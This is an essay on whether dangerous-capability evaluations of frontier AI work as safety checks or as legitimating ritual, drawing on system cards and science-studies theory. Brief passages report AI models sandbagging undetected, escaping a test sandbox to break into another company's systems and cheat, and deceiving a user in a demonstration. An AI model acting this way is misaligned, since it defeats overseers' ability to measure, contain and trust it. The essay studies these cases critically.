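# Are dangerous-capability evaluations of AI a working safety check or a legitimating ritual?

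## How dangerous-capability tests work and how a result reaches a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before a release and cite the results to argue that the risk is acceptable. People dispute whether the tests work as a safety check, so that a bad result changes what a company does, or as a ritual that mainly lends authority to the companies and experts behind them.

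The founding statement of the practice, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), proposed tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It distinguished what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misbehavior. Capability tests therefore measure a worst case. The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause harm.

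### From a threat to a task

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the usual procedure to four steps. Evaluators describe a way a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the harmful act), and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the company is supposed to act, for example by holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk.

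Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, is a well-documented case. In April 2026 Anthropic published its system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards. The biological tests in it are based on Anthropic's frontier safety policy, its published rules on what it tests for and how it will respond. The policy describes two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or other action. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help expert-backed teams make a novel weapon with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19.

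Applying the threshold requires a judgement about what "significantly" means. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help with novel weapons by making experts more productive. It instead read the threshold as a much larger step, like having a world-leading expert always on hand, and found that Mythos Preview fell short of that. Anthropic said it would probably reword the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), a longer argument about the overall risk from its models, lists an updated novel-weapons threshold.

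Evaluators must also use judgement in choosing a proxy. They cannot let a model help build a real weapon, so they test a skill that a weapon-maker would need. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model's failure at the proxy is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous thing without that skill.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a question set. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used multiple-choice virology questions, some with images, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Software can mark the answers, so a company can repeat the test on many versions of a model during training. But question sets quickly become too easy as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions released in July 2024. By that September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored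 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by human experts with internet access.

In an agent task, the model uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rates these tasks by how long they take a skilled person. According to *The most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 interview with METR's founder Beth Barnes, models at the time had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour, such as a substantial programming problem. Seven months earlier, they had the same chance on tasks that would take an expert about 30 minutes. Current models can complete far longer tasks.

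Expert red-teaming puts specialists in the attacker's position. More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, worked through catastrophic scenarios with Mythos Preview and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 meant specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant rare insight that few experts could supply. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4. The experts praised how quickly the model pulled together published research, but found it overconfident and poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

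A human uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already have. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a demanding procedure on a published virus. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The groups were small, and no participant produced a complete protocol.

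A model that helps people write a good protocol may not help them carry it out in a laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, compares two studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used the internet alone. In the other, 153 participants did the physical work in a laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed its stages. The measured uplift also depends on the baseline. CSIS recommends comparing a model with whatever tools the attacker already has, while Anthropic compares it with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker.

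### Getting the model's best performance

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Staff gave the model search and research tools, studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to fix them. On the automated tests, they reported the highest score any version reached. In the virology trial, they also ran the model five times as an agent, without a human participant, to see whether people were failing to get the most out of it. Those runs averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the human group.

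Testers have no rule for deciding when they have tried hard enough to find a model's limit. Barnett and Thiergart think a company may be able to justify that decision for misuse by outsiders, because its testers can work with an unrestricted model while the public gets a monitored one. They see no clear way to justify it for harm that a model might cause on its own, because testers would need to get close to the model's true limit, and the model could underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, describes adversarial tests in which the model underperformed on purpose without being detected.

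### From a score to a threshold

Anthropic published the cutoffs it used to interpret its results. In red-teaming, it treated a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful signal that a model had reached the known-weapons threshold. For novel weapons, the signal was a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three. In the virology trial, a result counted as notable only if the group using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical errors.

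Mythos Preview scored exactly at the red-teaming mark for known weapons and missed the trial mark by a wide margin. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had passed the known-weapons threshold, and applied the matching safeguards anyway. It concluded that the model had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. The company's specialists write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision, which the marks inform but do not determine.

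Later models were harder to judge on novel weapons. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic again judged that the model was below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which is close to the wording of the threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 argued partly that the new model had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in an earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November release, agreed that the newest model should not trigger the threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have.

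Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic read scores more simply, emphasising whether a test could serve as a "rule-out" for a threshold. A rule-out test covers something so basic to the threat that a model that fails it cannot plausibly have reached the threshold. A "rule-in" test is hard enough that passing it is strong evidence that the model has reached the threshold.

Low scores carried so much weight because they supported a short argument for safety that did not depend on trusting safeguards. If a model cannot help with a weapon, nobody can trick it into helping. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that companies were implicitly reasoning that a model doing badly on a biology quiz could hardly help build a bioweapon. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, Barnes similarly said that capability tests mattered most for thinking the models of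 the time were safe.

A high score means a developer can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Scores kept rising, and in early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told the publication Transformer that he expected such arguments to fail within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the ceiling of many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left noisy trends and the impressions of Anthropic's own staff, which the company called inherently subjective. Its system cards now put less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

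### Safeguards and release

Once a model can do something dangerous, the argument for releasing it has to rest on the safeguards that prevent misuse. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on classifiers, programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also controlled who could get an exemption from them and took steps to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic also had to judge whether this protection was enough, and it considered the remaining risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible".

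The company then gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The company stated that its safety policy had not required this restriction. So the test findings shaped this release because management chose to act on them, not because a threshold rule required it.

Later releases built safeguards into the product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. Crossing a threshold does not necessarily stop a broad release. OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and its first to reach Critical, the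 top level on its scale for cybersecurity capability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the designation followed weeks of testing. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model use tools.

### Who runs the tests, from GPT-4 to late 2026

Company teams do most of the testing and start earliest, while the model is still in training. Shevlane and colleagues thought these teams were irreplaceable because they know the model's design and have deeper access to it. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted outside researchers and independent auditors to take part, but noted in 2023 that few such auditors existed.

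METR was one of the first. Barnes, who had left OpenAI in 2022, founded it as ARC Evals, a division of the Alignment Research Center. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. The group became a separate nonprofit called METR in December 2023. Apollo Research (2024), which says it started in May 2023, focuses on models that deceive their users. For the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its user.

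Governments followed, with Britain setting up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, around the time of the summit. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Companies were also making test results part of their own policies. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was giving models to government bodies and other outside groups to test for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks.

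Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models took information that helped them cheat on the test. Apollo Research argued that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and cited incident disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests as a reason.

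By the autumn some evaluators were starting to work inside the companies. In October METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that some safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of what the company had promised.

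## The theory that predicts ritual, and what would count for or against it

Letting more testers into the companies does not settle whether the testers' findings will constrain anyone. The expectation that they mostly will not comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of science and expertise, and from related research on organisations. This research covers Victorian lecturers, schools, auditors, missiles and a nuclear plant. It suggests that experts and organisations that need public trust will develop procedures that win it, and that these procedures can survive whether or not they prevent harm.

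### How experts mark off their territory

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists publicly distinguish science from other activities and what they gain by it, rather than trying to define the difference, as philosophers had long done. He used the term boundary work for the way scientists credit science with selected characteristics that set it apart from a rival activity. One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as factual and useful when competing with the clergy, but as pure, abstract theory when competing with engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs many Britons thought owed nothing to scientists.

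Gieryn expected boundary work when a profession wants to expand into others' territory, shut out rivals, or protect its autonomy by placing blame elsewhere. A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences illustrates the third case. The Reagan administration wanted tighter control over scientific publication because it feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research. The Academy's panel replied that university science was basic knowledge and had played a very small part in the leak. Yet in the same report, the panel defended generous support for university science by arguing that military and civilian technology depended on it. The panel stressed the pure or the applied side of science depending on which served its purpose, but Gieryn did not accuse it of bad faith, because science really is both.

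In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff applied the idea to regulation, where agencies rely on scientific advisers. A passage reproduced by STS Infrastructures describes this work as a study of how advisers and agencies strategically separate political tasks from scientific ones. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, for instance, but an agency under attack is safer if it can present it as a scientific finding. Jasanoff found that advisers and officials often made better policy when they let the two kinds of task mix, and she did not conclude that scientific advice was a sham.

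Applied to AI, the argument would be that evaluators gain authority by turning the question of whether a model is safe enough to release into a technical one that people with their skills can answer. The argument could be true even if their answers are correct.

### Ceremony, decoupling and audit

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why so many organisations have departments, plans and procedures that barely affect the daily work. They proposed that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, even when it doesn't make the work more efficient. Accepted techniques bring the same benefit: "Their use displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence."

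Structures adopted for this reason often fit the work badly, and close inspection would put the misfit on record. Organisations therefore let their practice diverge from their formal procedures, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, and inspection becomes ceremonial.

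Some organisations can do this more easily than others. Customers and governments can inspect a car and take its maker to court, but they cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. A safety evaluation is meant to help prevent a catastrophe, and the absence of a catastrophe is harder to inspect than a car or a graduate. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or the company may have been lucky. If Meyer and Rowan are right, we should expect a good deal of ceremony in such a field.

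In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He traced this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors often examined an organisation's system of controls instead of the work those controls were supposed to govern. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, refers to the resulting kind of checking, which produces reassurance whether or not it finds or changes anything.

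Power described two ways for an audit to go wrong, decoupling and colonisation. In colonisation, the audit changes the organisation a great deal, because staff reshape their work into something an auditor can check. People who cite Power sometimes overlook this and take him to mean that audits do nothing. An AI company would be an example of colonisation if it had its staff focus on whatever the standard tests measure and neglected dangers that nobody had a test for.

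Power also had doubts about the thesis. In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) granted that many of the thesis's claims needed more empirical support, but suggested that the argument could extend to other kinds of monitoring. Maltby (2007) rejected the diagnosis outright in *There is no such thing as an audit society*. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) wrote that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may enhance them. His theory therefore gives a reason to check whether AI testing is a ritual, but it cannot establish that it is.

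### The Windscale Inquiry

The best worked example of a technical procedure absorbing a political dispute comes from British nuclear policy. In the 1970s British Nuclear Fuels Limited planned a plant at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, to recover uranium and plutonium from used reactor fuel. After protests, the government held a public inquiry from June to November 1977 (Parker, 1978, *The Windscale Inquiry*). A High Court judge led it, with one medical and one engineering assessor. The judge recommended building the plant at once. A hostile review, *Windscale Report*, called this conclusion "a nuclear apologia" in its subtitle.

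Brian Wynne studied the inquiry while taking part in it on the objectors' side. In *Science and Law as Conflict-Resolving Institutions*, Wynne (1983) recounts an episode about Ravenglass, an estuary near the pipe that carried Windscale's waste into the Irish Sea. The objectors were arguing that nobody had proper control over the plant's effects. To support this, they wanted to show that research on contamination in the estuary was inadequate, especially with a large expansion planned. They asked a government scientist whether anyone had ever made certain measurements, and the scientist said no.

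Parker stopped the proceedings. He thought the objectors were alleging that the air at Ravenglass was dangerously contaminated, and he wanted someone to measure it immediately so that it would no longer be a matter of opinion. According to Wynne, this surprised even the government and industry scientists, because they knew how hard the readings would be to interpret. Staff hurriedly took the measurements and found contamination well below the official limits. The objectors were then accused of scaremongering.

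They had originally questioned whether the institutions in charge knew enough and could be trusted with a bigger plant. A single air reading could not answer that, yet it ended the discussion. Wynne found a similar preference for tangible evidence in a review of American compensation claims for cancer deaths. Courts upheld claims that blamed a fall or a blow far more often than claims that blamed long exposure to a known carcinogen, although accepted science gave more support to the exposure claims. The counterpart in AI would be a company citing a benchmark score in reply to an objection about how it manages risk.

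Wynne based his 1982 book *Rationality and Ritual* on the inquiry. He told Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), in the interview *Strife of Brian*, that the book's thesis was that a particular legal and scientific idea of rationality had become a ritual that gave political commitments public authority, partly by making the public passive.

Wynne took part in the inquiry himself, and some of the record supports its defenders, since people did get to raise broad questions. According to the UK Parliament record, the environment secretary told the Commons in March 1978 that national and international issues far larger than the planning application had taken up most of the hearing. He also departed from the usual procedure, under which he would have decided the case himself. Greenhalgh, in *After Parker*, counts two public debates before the inquiry and two in the Commons after the report. Wynne's evidence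 is strongest on what happened to one of the broad questions when the judge treated it as a matter of fact, but a single episode cannot show that the ritual determined the outcome.

### Whether a test resembles the real thing

Even when a test measures the right thing, its result may not apply outside the test. Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, argued in the 1990s that every test depends on a judgement that what happened under test conditions is similar enough to what will happen in use. The test itself can't establish this similarity, so someone has to argue for it, and others can dispute it.

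Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, gives an example. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California at a target area in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Critics argued that the different route could introduce errors that no test flight had revealed. Defenders answered that engineers understood the relevant physics well enough to correct for such errors. More test flights over the Pacific could not resolve the disagreement.

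AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they use a safe proxy for a weapons task, or infer from a written protocol what a novice could do in a laboratory. Critics can raise this objection against any test, so it does not show that a particular test is a ritual. It matters more whether evaluators openly defend the similarity between the test and the real task, and whether they would accept evidence against it.

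### From ethics-washing to safety-washing

A less academic version of the suspicion used the word "washing". In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues recalled that polluting industries responded to public anger in the late 1960s and early 1970s with advertising that presented them as friends of the earth, a practice later called greenwashing. They suspected that technology companies were doing the same. Ben Wagner had warned in 2018 of "ethics-washing", writing that companies were embracing ethics to escape regulation. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise on its AI principles, then dissolved it nine days later amid criticism of its membership, and many commentators used Wagner's term for the episode.

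Elettra Bietti argued in 2020 that the critics were overreaching too. She thought "ethics bashing", the wholesale dismissal of ethics as corporate cover, threw away the moral reasoning people needed to criticise companies. Some of the accused projects also looked more naive than cynical. Mike Cook, an AI researcher, told VentureBeat in *The limitations of AI safety tools* that a set of OpenAI safety tools seemed to him closer to wishful thinking than to ethics-washing.

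The word "safetywashing" seems to have entered wide use in AI safety circles through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 1 July 2022. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a butterfly reserve in California but many millions on advertisements about it. Scholl predicted that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have reason to exaggerate how much their projects helped with it. He had searched for earlier uses of the word and found few. A reader replied that people in AI ethics had used it often in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, which would explain the sparse search results.

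The label "safety-washing" spread quickly. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) listed tactics such as confusing safety with other desirable qualities of a product. After the British government's summit at Bletchley Park that November, AlgoSoc's academic opinion piece *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applied the term to the event and the legitimacy that world leaders had lent it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the term a statistical meaning, applying it to supposed safety benchmarks whose scores mostly track a model's general ability.

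People who use the term "safety-washing" disagree about whether it implies an intention to deceive. Here it means presenting an activity as evidence of more safety than it shows or brings about, whatever the motive. An activity presented this way can still do some good. Scholl guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment mildly, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care.

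### A reconstruction and its rival

The prediction that dangerous-capability evaluations would turn into a ritual is one that readers have reconstructed from general theory now that the tests exist. Gieryn, Meyer and Rowan, Wynne, Power and the others did not make it in the founding texts, none of which is about AI. Scholl came closest to a forecast, months before outside evaluators tested GPT-4, but he wrote about the field's incentives in general and did not mention capability tests.

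Someone who already knows how the companies behave can always find a concept in the theory that fits. If a company ignores its tests, they can call it decoupling, and if it becomes obsessed with them, they can call it colonisation. A match between the theory and known facts is therefore weak evidence, and only a prediction that could have failed deserves much weight.

The same research tradition also supports the opposite expectation, that ceremonial rules can later become binding. Part of the reason, according to Meyer and Rowan, is that staff who publicly commit to a procedure also commit to making things work behind the scenes, and the confidence this creates is "in no way fraudulent". Later sociologists called the process that closes the gap between formal rules and actual practice recoupling.

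Wendy Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* (1998) followed the US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal dam-building agency, after a 1969 law required it to study the environmental effects of its projects. Many of its engineers saw the studies as a hurdle. The analysts it hired to do them took them seriously, and the government eventually gave up the Orme Dam in Arizona, which the engineers had wanted for decades. In a less happy case, published by Tim Hallett in 2010, a new principal at an American primary school began enforcing accountability standards that had existed mainly on paper. The teachers were used to running their own classrooms, and the enforcement threw the school into turmoil.

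In both cases somebody used a rule that already existed. A frontier safety policy might work the same way even if a company wrote it to reassure people, because employees, journalists or a court could later hold the company to its text. A dispute below Scholl's post was about this point. One researcher recommended a questionnaire for papers that claim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Another expected it to become box-ticking, like the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. A third replied that a bad answer on a form at least gives critics something specific to attack.

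### Five tests

The ritual reading and the recoupling argument can each be made to fit a lot of awkward evidence, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count against them. Five questions cover most of this.

**Does a bad result change a decision?** Good results don't help answer this, because a company has no reason to change its plans when a test finds nothing wrong. If a company delays, narrows or cancels a release because of a bad result, and loses money or ground to competitors by doing so, that is strong evidence against the ritual reading. It is hard, however, to show that the result caused the decision. The restricted release of Mythos Preview suggests that findings can affect decisions, but no rule required the restriction, so the case is little evidence of what less cautious managers would do with the same finding.

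**Do thresholds hold once a model reaches them?** The Academy's report drew a sharp line between basic and applied science where the panel needed one and a faint line where it did not. A company could treat a threshold the same way, reading it strictly while its models are far below it and generously as they come close. The timing and direction of revisions are more informative than the fact of revision, since the first thresholds were partly guesswork. The ritual theory would be hard to defend if a company fixed the meaning of a threshold before seeing the scores, then accepted the burdensome response when a model crossed it. If every revision came just before a model reached the threshold and permitted that model's release, the theory would be well supported.

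**Is the evaluator free to criticise the company?** Meyer and Rowan mention consultants whose effect on productivity is hard to demonstrate but whose approval helps an organisation look legitimate. They also noticed that US federal authorities tended to evaluate social programmes run by states and private bodies, but usually not their own. Evaluators are freer to find fault when they do not depend on the organisation they examine. An evaluator that published damaging findings and kept its access and income would count against the ritual theory. A lack of published criticism is harder to interpret, because the company may have fixed the problem in private. Contracts and sources of funding are therefore better evidence than the tone of a report.

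**Can outsiders check the evidence?** Wynne's later career includes a good example. In the early 1980s he worked at an international research institute in Austria, which had published an influential computer study of the world's energy future. The study concluded that the world needed a great many nuclear power stations. Wynne and Bill Keepin, a former member of the modelling team, went through the models' inputs, workings and outputs. They found that the elaborate simulation added nothing, because the results followed directly from the assumptions and anyone could have worked them out on a pocket calculator. They invited the modellers to correct them. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who had staked his reputation on the study, asked colleagues to review the critique and reported that he could find nothing wrong with it.

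Wynne and Keepin could make their case because they were able to examine the models, and their case would have failed if the simulation had turned out to contribute substantially to the results. AI companies have good reasons to keep some weapons-related results secret, so full publication would be an unreasonable standard. Strong evidence against the ritual reading would be that qualified, independent reviewers could see enough to prove a company's conclusion wrong if it were wrong, and were free to say so in public.

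**Do evaluators let in other relevant expertise?** Excluding outsiders is, on its own, weak evidence of ritual. In another of Gieryn's cases, anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh kept phrenologists out of lecture halls and learned societies. The anatomists were protecting their own authority, but phrenologists judged character by feeling the bumps on people's heads, and few people would now object to their exclusion. The number of outsiders included is also weak evidence, because a company can invite dozens of experts and ask them only to rate a model's answers to questions the company has already chosen. At Ravenglass the objectors were present throughout and still lost control of their question. It would count against the ritual reading if people from another field changed what the evaluators tested or how they interpreted it, over the company's initial preference.

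A determined sceptic could explain away all five by calling a cancelled release publicity, calling a harsh outside review a display of openness, and insisting that any threshold a company kept to must have been set where keeping to it would do the company no harm. Karl Popper held that a theory is unscientific if no observation could refute it. Gieryn lists this among the attempts to define science that later scholars found inadequate, but it is still a reasonable test of a single claim. If the charge of ritual fits anything a company might do, it cannot distinguish a careful company from a careless one, and it gives neither a reason to behave better. Defenders can also protect their view from refutation by saying that the practice is young and will constrain companies in time, so those who argue this should be willing to say by what year.

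## Field studies of who counts as an AI safety expert

Sociologists, computer scientists and philosophers have begun to study who works on AI safety and whose knowledge the field uses. Their results bear on whether evaluators let in other relevant expertise. Most of these studies looked at AI safety as a whole, so their findings may not apply to the people who test for dangerous capabilities.

### How people become AI safety experts

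Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is the habits a group of experts uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. Ahmed and colleagues looked for these habits in web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

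Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends free time on safety papers from the community's forums. The student learns from the same circle of people what the problem is, who the experts are and where to find work, though nobody in the story excludes anyone.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, takes from the study by Ahmed and colleagues the worries that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has outsized influence over policy. It also notes that Ahmed and colleagues set no minimum standard for good research. Their description of the community therefore doesn't show whether it tests models well. They also wrote as critics, in a journal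 issue that Tech Policy Press described as being about how the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

The sociologists Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal gave a more sympathetic reading in *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for an August 2026 conference. They first examined a sample of technical experiments to see how researchers make a speculative danger, such as an AI system that turns on its users, observable. The researchers used stress tests, small-scale models of the danger, telltale patterns of behaviour, and "existence proofs", which show that something can happen. Apollo Research's demonstration for the 2023 summit, in which a model deceived its user, looks like an existence proof. It made the danger vivid but did not estimate how often it would occur.

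Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal then mapped who worked with whom on a selection of safety publications, and found that people with both academic and corporate credentials held the network together. Finally, they read job advertisements. Thieser and Eyal had presented at Stanford an earlier analysis of 168 postings, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted both academic rigour and industry innovation, and independent thinkers who were also team players. They described the work somewhat vaguely, which Thieser and Eyal considered strategic.

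The three sociologists compared AI safety to a trading zone, where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments can exchange people and resources without first agreeing on what the field is. They did not treat this vagueness as immaturity or deception. On this account, the boundary around AI safety expertise is fairly loose, and people who can move between institutions are in demand. But the 168 postings came from 80,000 Hours, a careers site with ties to effective altruism, so the analysis would tend to miss employers outside the community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

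### Two literatures with little contact

Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination by hiring software. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. (Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind.) They used a language model to grade each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

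In 95.4% of the papers, ethics and safety researchers did not engage substantively with each other's field. Of the 163 papers that did, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to join them, and 32 rejected the other field's framing. Ethics researchers wrote 26 of those 32. They also used participatory methods, which involve the people an AI system affects, while safety researchers almost never did.

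In the same study, 74.65% of the ethics papers and 76.09% of the safety papers raised the question of what safety claims and tests can establish. Some ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might instead be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

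These percentages cover only the 163 papers that engaged with the other field, 71 from ethics and 92 from safety, which makes them an unusual sample. A second language model sorted the papers by theme, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check its sorting against independent human judgement. Still, the finding does not fit well with the idea that insiders believe in the tests and outsiders doubt them. Some safety researchers say in print that the tests are weak, which they would have reason to avoid if they were protecting a ritual.

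Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted collaborations instead. Among 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two fields. The separation may be less complete than it sounds, because the study classified work by its keywords, and 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The study also left out preprints, a serious omission for anyone interested in evaluators, because much safety research never goes to a conference.

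### What the choice of test leaves out

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from an imagined catastrophe and ends with a score or an expert rating. Someone who knows how to culture a virus or break into a server has an obvious role in it. A tenant whom screening software wrongly rejected also knows something about harm from AI, but no step in the evaluation calls for that knowledge. A safety engineer might want to know what happens when a monitoring system fails while the person who understands it is away, but testing the model on its own will not show that.

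Leaving these people out may be a simple division of labour, as when a team tests only for help with bioweapons. If the team, or a company citing its results, presents the test as settling whether the model is safe, the exclusion becomes boundary work, Gieryn's term for the way experts mark off their territory. What the excluded people know then seems to be about something other than safety.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defended a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They thought many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and reserve the term for catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini wanted the field to judge each project on its merits and to include researchers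 on social harms in political discussions of safety. They also objected to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which they saw as in tension with the broad definition, so including safety engineers would not automatically open the field to other researchers.

Lawmakers also disagree about what "safety" means. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compared the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with a California bill mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could be safe under one and unsafe under the other. Wang took the question "safety for whom?" from a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave around the time of Britain's 2023 summit. Harris had asked whether explicit deepfakes made by an abusive partner were not existential for the woman in them.

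However, a broad definition of safety does not determine who should run a particular test. Measuring whether a model can help someone grow a virus requires people who have grown viruses, and a sociologist might add nothing. The case for including outsiders is strongest where their methods would change the result. One example is research with human participants, because a model's score cannot show what a person would manage to do with its help.

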